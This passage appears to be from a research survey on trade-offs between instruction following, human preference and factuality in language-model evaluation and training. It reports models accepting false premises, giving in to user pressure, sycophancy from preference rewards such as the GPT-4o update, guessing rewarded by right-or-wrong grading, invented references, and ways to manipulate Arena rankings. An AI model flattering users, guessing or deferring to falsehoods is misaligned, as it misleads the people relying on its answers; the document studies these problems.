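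| Length limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |
| 50 words | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 3,000 words | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |

As Dora's explanation predicts, GPT-5.1's extra errors almost disappear when there is room for a correction. But Gemini and DeepSeek do worse with 3,000 words than with 50. Perhaps any stated length makes a request look like a writing task, so these models produce the text without correcting the premise.

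*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) also found that models challenge false claims less often when the user makes a writing request. The researchers turned about 13,000 claims into prompts at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. With reasoning switched on, models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims overall and 37% to 70% at the most demanding level. At that level, the user explicitly asks for support for a false claim, so a model has to disobey to be truthful.

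Short answers aren't always less accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that a word limit raised large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points, apparently because their longer answers had introduced mistakes. However, Hakim ran this test only on 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had beaten large ones on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have helped the large models. The problems also had correct answers, whereas a question with a false premise requires the model to object to the premise.

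Brevity can also inflate grounding scores, since short answers make fewer claims. In a 50-question test in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers scored higher than detailed ones before an adjustment for length. After it, detailed answers scored higher, 0.82 to 0.71. The adjustment is rough because the instructions determined the length.

### Pressure to agree

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, to separate different kinds of pressure. The system prompt told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could then include any combination of four additions:

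- Directive control: the model must do as the user says and not argue.
- Personal derogation: failing to give the answer the user wants will prove that the model isn't as smart as people claim.
- Conditional approval: the user will keep using the model only if it answers the way the user prefers.
- Reality denial: the model must not mention outside facts that contradict the user, and must answer as if the user's description of reality is correct.

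The researchers used about 30,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and CMMLU, which test academic knowledge in English and Chinese. They made 32 versions of each question by pairing two system prompts with every combination of four optional additions. They measured factuality as the share of questions the model answered correctly, counting replies without a valid option as wrong. To measure deference, they added a note that the user believed a particular wrong option, and an LLM judge decided whether the model gave in.

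They estimated each factor's effect with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_S·S + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + β₃D₃ + β₄D₄ + interactions.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer (or of giving in), S is the system prompt, and each D is one of the four additions. Every factor is −1 when off and +1 when on, so switching it on multiplies the odds by e^(2β). For Qwen3-32B, reality denial has a coefficient of −0.505 on factuality, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.36. From a hypothetical baseline of 80% correct (odds of 4 to 1), accuracy would fall to about 59%. An and colleagues don't report baseline accuracies.

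The table converts their coefficients for the two strongest factors into multipliers. Effects in parentheses weren't statistically significant.

| Model | Odds of a correct answer: satisfaction-first prompt | Odds of a correct answer: reality denial | Odds of giving in: satisfaction-first prompt | Odds of giving in: reality denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | × 0.02 | × 0.03 | × 9.7 | × 109 |
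| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 0.32 | (× 1.2) | × 3.2 | (× 1.2) |
| Qwen3-Max | × 0.64 | (× 0.90) | (× 2.0) | × 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | × 0.20 | × 0.36 | × 5.0 | × 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | × 0.22 | × 0.38 | × 5.5 | × 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | × 0.10 | × 0.26 | × 5.1 | × 4.9 |

The satisfaction-first prompt made every model less accurate. GPT-5 reacted far more strongly than the others. Its multiplier for reality denial, an explicit instruction to answer as if the user were right, would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to about 20%. Some of that drop could come from replies that didn't name a valid option, but a model that complies with reality denial is also following instructions well. Reality denial hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy.

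The other additions had mixed effects. Telling the model not to argue more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of a correct answer but more than halved Qwen3-8B's. An and colleagues suggest that a firm command makes some models stick more closely to the task and answer format.

Few users write like this, so the multipliers are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The system prompt is the more realistic factor, since a developer could easily ask a chatbot to be supportive and accommodating. Training can also make a model agreeable without such a prompt.

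### One false question, three answers

Suppose a user asks the question about Scott and adds "Answer in one sentence."

The *obedient answer* is: "Scott turned back because his party was too short of food to go on."

The *long correction* is "Scott did not turn back. He and four companions reached the South Pole on January 17, 1912, about five weeks after Roald Amundsen. All five died on the return journey. You may be thinking of Ernest Shackleton, who turned back in 1909."

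The *short correction* is: "Scott did not turn back but reached the Pole in January 1912, about five weeks after Roald Amundsen."

| | Constraint checker | Fact checker | Voter who believes the premise | Voter who looks it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient answer | Pass | 0 of 2 claims true | 1st | 3rd |
| Long correction | Fail | 7 of 7 true | 2nd | 2nd |
| Short correction | Pass | 3 of 3 true | 3rd | 1st |

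The voters' rankings are guesses. A voter who believes the premise might well find the long correction convincing. But the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study penalized refusals more than errors, and a correction can feel like a refusal to someone who expected a reason.

Both corrections would pass a test designed for false premises. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), for example, accepts an answer that corrects the premise, rejects it or reframes the question. A recall test such as AA-Omniscience wouldn't detect the problem, because its questions have correct answers.

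The effect on a ranking depends on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labeled 100 real questions to chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. A hypothetical test could put 100 such questions to three otherwise perfect models, with a one-sentence limit on each answer. A model that keeps to the limit and leaves false premises uncorrected scores 100% on constraints and 87% on truth. One that corrects them at length scores 87% on constraints and 100% on truth, so the two scores rank these models in opposite orders. A third model that corrects them in one sentence scores 100% on both.

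### Whether the conflict is inherent

*SEIF* (2026), which trains models on difficult instructions, counts requirements as conflicting only if no possible answer can meet them all, as when a prompt asks for one sentence in three paragraphs. A tight word limit only makes the task harder. By this rule, truth and length don't conflict in the Scott prompt, because the short correction satisfies both.

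Some models find such answers reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never treated a false premise as fact when Chen and colleagues added just a length limit, and it did so only 4% of the time with the full task language. Brevity did hurt the older Claude models in Phare. But a model has to recognize a falsehood to correct it at any length, and Phare's satirical stories are probably harder to recognize as false than Chen and colleagues' premises, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% of the time when they were presented alone.

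Most false premises can probably be corrected briefly, since "that didn't happen" fits almost any word limit. A correction may not be possible if the answer must be a single year or fill a form with no space for comments. Instructions can also rule out corrections more directly. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash treated the false premise as fact 17% of the time when the only restriction was a 50-word limit, and 97% of the time when the user also demanded plain facts with no caveats or disclaimers. The model could still have stated the correct fact plainly, but then it couldn't have written the paragraph the user wanted.

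Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, studied a constraint that is hard to satisfy truthfully. The prompts asked for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, though much of the best-known work in computer science appears at conferences. The models had no search tool and had to fill in every field for each article.

| Of 250 references | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
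|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real, but altered to look like a journal article | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Invented | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Fully accurate, whether or not from a journal | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |

Niimi concludes that reasoning makes models more obedient but less truthful. Reasoning led both models to alter and invent more references, but it also helped them find more that were both accurate and from journals. The counts imply that GPT-5.2 went from at most 31 such references to at least 133, and Gemini from at most 53 to at least 58. The prompt gave the models no way to admit that the list was incomplete, and Niimi recommends giving them one.

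No study seems to have counted how often real prompts can't be followed truthfully. About a fifth of Arena prompts set specific requirements. If these were as likely as the rest to contain a false premise, roughly 3% of all Arena prompts would have both. Prompts that can't be followed truthfully should be a small part of that 3%, though requests for one-sided articles would add some.

Wang and colleagues found that methods that catch more false premises usually reject more true ones too, so developers can't solve the problem just by making models more suspicious. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, working without documents or extra reasoning, correctly rejected 93% of false premises but accepted only 33% of true ones. If 13% of questions have a false premise, a loss of 0.15 points on the other 87% cancels out a one-point gain on those with false premises. With that weighting, asking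 the question without special instructions about premises worked best.

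## How training for one score changes the others

A prompt can make a truthful answer harder to give, and training can create a similar conflict in the model itself. Developers can use any of the three scores as a reward in post-training, and the scores they leave out can rise, fall or stay the same.

A constraint checker can supply a training reward directly because it is a program that returns pass or fail. Preferences are harder to turn into a reward because people can't vote on all the millions of answers a model writes in training. A factuality reward requires a stored answer or an LLM judge, and a decision about how much reward to give "I don't know."

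### Rewards from preferences

Developers usually collect votes on a limited number of answer pairs and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, using the same Bradley–Terry idea as Arena but for answers instead of models:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The language model then learns to write answers with a high r. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training:

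m = log(π(chosen) / π(rejected)) − log(π₀(chosen) / π₀(rejected)).

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it. Training increases m, so the model becomes more likely to write the answer people chose and less likely to write the other one. No term in the formula measures whether an answer is true. If voters chose the Shackleton answer over the curt one, DPO would teach the model to write more answers like the Shackleton one.

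Preference training can improve scores on tests of constraint following. Pyatkin and colleagues list results for Tülu 3 8B before and after its DPO stage. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 12.4% to 33.5%, and its IFEval score from 72.8% to 81.1%. This fits the close agreement between IFEval and Arena across a wide range of models.

The effect on factuality is less reliable. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary DPO. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and, separately, for factuality. The hallucination rate is the share of answers graded below 5 for factuality.

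| Model | Helpfulness, before → after DPO | Hallucination rate, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.90 → 8.13 | 7.2% → 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.30 → 7.34 | 7.2% → 9.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.79 → 6.98 | 9.8% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.21 → 7.33 | 18.2% → 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.57 → 6.36 | 25.8% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.76 → 5.92 | 42.4% → 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.51 → 5.02 | 43.2% → 40.0% |

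Helpfulness rose in all seven models, and hallucination rose in five. The two exceptions started with by far the highest hallucination rates, so they had the most room to improve. Some of the increases, particularly Qwen2.5-14B's, are small enough to be chance. The researchers had also added deliberately corrupted answers to the data and balanced the pairs by factuality, so ordinary preference data might have a weaker effect.

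### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of preference training in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

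Among other changes, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose two answers compete in training, with invented scores from each reward:

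| | Main reward | User feedback | Total with 30% weight on feedback | Total with 70% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite correction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Agreeing with a mistake | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The correction earns the higher combined reward until the weight on feedback reaches 60%, and beyond that the model learns to agree. Only the weighting has changed, and each reward may look reasonable by itself. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

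OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users' reactions were positive. In effect, the company trained the model partly on one measure of preference and then relied on another to check it.

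The episode shows that preference rewards can make a model more agreeable, but OpenAI gives no factuality scores for the update, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model lost. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI's explanation of which ones mattered was an early assessment. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a reward based on Arena votes led evaluators to accept more wrong answers, is clearer evidence of how preference rewards affect truthfulness.

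### Models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured accuracy in a controlled experiment on a related kind of training, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version.

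| Test | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical questions) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (popular myths) | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.43 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so it probably refers to harder conditions than the plain questions.

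Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm answers were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. So the warmth itself seems to be responsible for the extra errors.

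Most of the warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a developer who checked only those two tests would have seen almost nothing wrong. The models apparently still had the knowledge but were less willing to contradict people.

The models in Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), learned from rewritten examples, not votes, so the study didn't test preference training. Raters confirmed that the answers seemed warmer, which isn't quite the same as preferring them. But Arena's voters tend to choose answers with a positive tone, so a developer who trains on their votes could end up with some of the same warmth. A developer can also ask for warmth in a system prompt. The preprint reports that warm instructions alone raised errors by up to 14 points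 in one model when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than fine-tuning did.

### Rewards from constraint checkers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with IFBench-style checks as the reward. They attached several constraints to each of roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a program checked them, and the training algorithm made the better-scoring answers more likely. The training constraints included IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, but none of IFBench's.

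| Model and training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 |
| The same, plus checker rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 66.4 |
| The same, plus checker and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only, plus checker rewards | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 59.4 |

Training Tülu with rewards from a constraint checker made it much better at following constraints, including types absent from that training. It also lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate by more than a third. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, so the model had become worse at ordinary chat as well as at prompts where a constraint interferes with the answer.

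The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is an extreme case. It obeyed IFBench's constraints more often than GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading chatbots of early 2025, yet almost never won a comparison on AlpacaEval. It had gone straight from pretraining to training on checker rewards, skipping the usual post-training, so it lacked much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use before that training began.

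GPT-4.1 also compared Tülu's answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts from before and after this training, and gave the earlier answers higher grades. But it was given each prompt without its constraint, which puts a model that follows the constraints at a disadvantage. For example, if the user wants a one-sentence summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet, a good answer will look odd to a judge that hasn't been given that rule. The AlpacaEval result is therefore better evidence of a real loss.

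The evaluation included no dedicated factuality test. The closest was MMLU, on which Tülu's score fell by 2.3 points. That drop suggests a small loss of knowledge, but it is only weak evidence of whether the model makes things up in a long answer.

Pyatkin and colleagues then tried a mixed reward. If V is the reward from the checker and S is a reward model's score for the whole answer, the final reward is:

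| Checker's reward | Reward model's score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| V above 0 | S above 7 | V + 1 |
| V above 0 | S of 7 or less | V − 0.5 |
| V of 0 or less | Any | V |

If a prompt has one constraint worth one point, the mixed reward gives 2 to a good answer that meets it, 0.5 to a page of repeated keywords that meets it, and 0 to a good answer that fails it. The mixed reward therefore discourages nonsense, but nonsense that meets the constraint still scores higher than a good answer that doesn't.

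With this reward, Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate fell by 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 under checker rewards alone. But its improvement was less than half as large on IFEval and only about a quarter as large on IFBench. For each point it gained on IFBench, it lost about 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.6 under checker rewards alone. The two training runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the comparison isn't exact.

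### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding correct answers to make a model more factual teaches it to guess. A later version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Each may appear in its training data only once or not at all. They prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training data reasonably well must make errors on such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and to answer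 only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But if only correct answers earn a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The expected score from answering is then

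p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score. At t = 0.75 it is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, apparently a slip), and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions and can estimate its exact chance of answering each one correctly. That chance is 90% for 50 of the questions, 60% for 30, and 20% for 20. The table shows the model's expected results with three strategies.

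| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 67 | 33 | **67** | 34 | −32 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 63 | 17 | 63 | **46** | 12 |
| Answer if more than 75% sure | 45 | 5 | 45 | 40 | **30** |

When false answers carry no penalty, the highest-scoring strategy gives four more correct answers than the middle strategy but produces 33 false ones. A developer who picks the most accurate version will get the one that always answers, even if nobody wanted a model that guesses.

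The same incentive exists outside factuality tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They count IFEval among the nine, although an abstention could pass some of its checks by accident. The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge whose grading guide may score an honest "I don't know" below a fairly helpful answer that contains a hallucination. Adding another hallucination benchmark would do little if developers mostly compete on other tests, so Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the popular tests themselves.

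This is an argument about incentives, and the 2025 paper doesn't train a model under the new scoring to test it. OpenAI's plain-language version, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They affect a model only if developers use them as rewards or to choose between versions. The size of the effect also depends on how well a model can estimate its chance of being right, and real models do this much less precisely than the one in the table.

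A model trained this way would decline to answer more often, which could lower its preference ranking if voters dislike refusals as much as the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study did.

### Factual recall after instruction tuning

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 pretrained models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. People graded the models' free-form answers to about 420 general-knowledge questions. The instruction-tuned versions were less accurate, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017). The effect size was 0.67 out of a maximum of 1, which measures how consistently the models got worse rather than how many percentage points they lost.

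The tuned versions were neither systematically better nor worse at multiple-choice factual questions, but many measures of their confidence predicted less accurately after tuning whether they were right. For free-form answers, some confidence measures improved. Accurate confidence matters for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because a model can follow a 75% threshold only if it can distinguish a 75% chance of being right from a 50% one.

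The drop in recall may partly come from the format of the test. Each prompt gave two worked examples and the start of the answer, which suits a pretrained model that continues patterns. A chatbot trained to reply in full sentences might do worse for that reason alone. The tuned versions had also gone through whatever mix of training their developers chose, so the study can't show whether training on preferences, training on constraints or something else caused the loss.

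The loss also does not happen in every case. The largest InstructGPT model gave far more true answers on TruthfulQA than the original GPT-3. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating popular myths, which is a different skill from recalling facts.

### Correcting the preference pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of preference training without rewarding false answers. Their method, F-DPO, modifies DPO. GPT-4o-mini first labels each answer in the training data as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the other is factual, F-DPO swaps them, so the model learns to prefer the factual answer.

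F-DPO also strengthens the training signal for pairs in which only the chosen answer is factual. It replaces m in the DPO formula with m − λ, where λ is usually 100, so the model must favor the factual answer by a much wider margin before the loss becomes small. When both answers are factual, or both are hallucinated, training uses people's preferences as before.

Most of the improvement comes from the margin. With ordinary DPO, Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 30.2%. Swapping alone reduced it to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and both together to 8.4%.

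The next table compares hallucination rates on the researchers' own test set and on AlpacaEval's prompts, which come from a different source.

| Model | Own test: DPO | Own test: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before training | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
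| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |

On the paper's own test, F-DPO beat ordinary DPO for all seven models and also produced the highest helpfulness scores for each. On AlpacaEval, it still usually beat DPO, but only four of the models hallucinated less than they had before this training. Qwen3-8B, the paper's most impressive example, hallucinated slightly more and became slightly less helpful. Most hallucination rates on AlpacaEval were already so low that these differences amount to a few answers.

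GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement could be a better fit to its judgments. The researchers report a correlation of 0.8 between its factuality assessments and human ones on a sample of answers. F-DPO also did better on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% on them before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

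Helpfulness may have risen along with factuality because the labeling prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to count an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or missing critical facts. F-DPO therefore also trained the models to give complete answers, which people and LLM judges tend to rate highly.

In these experiments, joint training reduced the harm that constraint training did to general answer quality (Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed reward) and the harm that preference training did to factual accuracy (F-DPO). Neither experiment tested constraint-following and human preference alongside a dedicated factuality test, so a model could have improved on two of these at the expense of the third.

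### Training and selecting for Arena

Developers can optimize for a particular leaderboard as well as for human preferences in general. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models and found that Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

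Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical models and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, about the same as for the leader in Arena's November 2026 table. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 10 points too high on average. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth in that table. New votes after the release would gradually remove this inflation, but not any real advantage from choosing the version that voters like most.

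Singh, Nan and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. According to their presentation slides, submitting identical models could raise a score, and submitting different versions raised it further.

Companies also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI models had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, respectively, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they fine-tuned a model with different proportions of Arena data, increasing the share from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

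Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so this experiment doesn't show how many points the data would add to a model's Arena rating, which is based on human votes. The higher win rates could mean that the model has become better in general or that it has learned what Arena's users tend to ask. Singh and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of overfitting to Arena.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize and had submitted its own models to Arena. They recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena published a response, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the extent of the problems as debated.

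In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that was tuned for conversation and differed from the model people could download. People who chose Maverick for its Arena rank were relying on votes for a model they couldn't get. The experimental version also fell in the ranking when Arena's researchers controlled for style and sentiment, which suggests that it won some of its votes through presentation.

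### Moving a model up without changing it

A dishonest developer could manipulate the ranking without changing the model. Fleisig and colleagues simulated three ways of doing this using about 100,000 public Arena votes for 55 models.

In strategic voting, the manipulator votes for the target model whenever it appears and, in other battles, votes for the worse answer to hurt the target's strong competitors. The manipulator has to know which anonymous models wrote the answers, but the researchers could often identify them from the text, with a precision above 80% for open-weight models. Voting this way raised some models by 15 places, and a slower method that recalculated the ratings before each vote raised some by 20.

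Strategic prompting is simpler. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly.

The remaining method, strategic nomination, adds extra copies of a third model. It works because a Bradley–Terry ranking is in effect a ranking by average win rate against all opponents. Suppose B beats A in 55% of their battles, and both also face C and D:

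| | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Average | Average with two extra copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 80% | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| B | 55% | 60% | 70% | 62% | 61% |

A takes the lead from B once the copies are added, although no model has changed and every vote is honest. In the simulations, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

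Combining the methods raised a model by up to 45 places, though a jump of many places can reflect a small change in rating when models are close together. The simulations allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about a tenth of the dataset. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the dataset. Two percent of Arena's 9.2 million votes in November 2026 would be about 184,000, although a newly listed model with only a few thousand votes should be easier to move.

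These methods would not change the model's scores on IFBench and AA-Omniscience. They can still distort other preference tests, because benchmarks such as Arena-Hard reuse prompts from Arena. If supporters have filled Arena with prompts that suit one model, later tests built from those prompts will favor similar models too.

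## How aggregate leaderboards combine the scores

An aggregate score can hide a trade-off, because a model that gains on one kind of evaluation and loses on another can keep the same total. How much each gain or loss counts depends on the rule for combining results, usually a weighted average. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its Intelligence Index, a ranking that VentureBeat reports developers and corporate buyers follow closely.

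### Inside the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on October 27. It has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%.

| Category | Test | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Reports and other office work that meet a rubric and beat other models' work |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completing steps in simulated business software |
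| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers about long PDFs that pass every rubric item |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that a project's maintainers would accept |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Command-line tasks that pass every automatic test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks that pass every automatic test |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Right answers to research-level physics problems |
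| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and a low hallucination rate (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Right answers to expert-level academic questions |

The index has no dedicated instruction-following test. Several of its tests include explicit requirements, but a model that fails one may have misread the instruction or been unable to do the work. The index has no proper grounding test either. GDP.pdf doesn't qualify, despite looking like one, because its LLM judge receives only the task, the answer and a single rubric item, without the PDF. The judge therefore can't catch an invented claim that no rubric item covers.

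No part of the index uses human votes. The part closest to a preference evaluation is AA-Briefcase, in which LLM judges from three companies compare the quality of analysis and presentation in two models' work. Artificial Analysis combines these verdicts with the rubric results into one rating, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase at launch with a rating of 1,812, which converts to 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its index score.

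The three kinds of evaluation have come and gone over the past year:

| Version | Instruction-following | Pairwise judgments by LLMs | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | IFBench | GDPval-AA | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | None | GDPval-AA v2 (20%) | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 (September 2026) | None | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDPval-AA v2 (10%) | 10% | 5% |
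| 5.0 (October 2026) | None | AA-Briefcase (15%) | 10% | 5% |

GDPval-AA compares models' work on tasks from 44 occupations. Accuracy and non-hallucination originally had equal weights, but accuracy has counted twice as much since June.

Removing the saturated IFBench from the Artificial Analysis index affected some models' scores more than others. At a weight of 6%, GPT-5.5's 17-point lead over the best Claude model on IFBench in May would be worth about one point in the index. The first index without IFBench gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 56 and GPT-5.5 a score of 55. If Opus 4.8 was about as weak on IFBench as earlier Claude models, keeping the test could have produced a tie.

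### What a weight of 5% can do

Hallucination rates among leading models in late 2026 range from about 4% to about 59%. At a weight of 5%, a 55-point difference in hallucination rate changes the index by 2.75 points.

A difference of 2.75 points is large compared with the gaps between the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index at launch with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. But 2.75 points would not lift a careful model to the top from much further down. Gemini 4 Argon had 50 points, and any model can gain at most five points from this component, by going from always guessing to never guessing.

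A weighted average also lets high scores on unrelated skills offset a model's guessing. FrontierCode has three times the weight of non-hallucination, so about 18 more points on FrontierCode make up for those 55 points. That weighting may be reasonable for a software company, but it is an odd choice for a law firm.

Small technical changes can have effects of the same size. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the LLMs that grade several of its tests, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7. VentureBeat reports that the company used repeated runs to estimate a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for version 4.0, but repeated runs don't capture errors by the graders.

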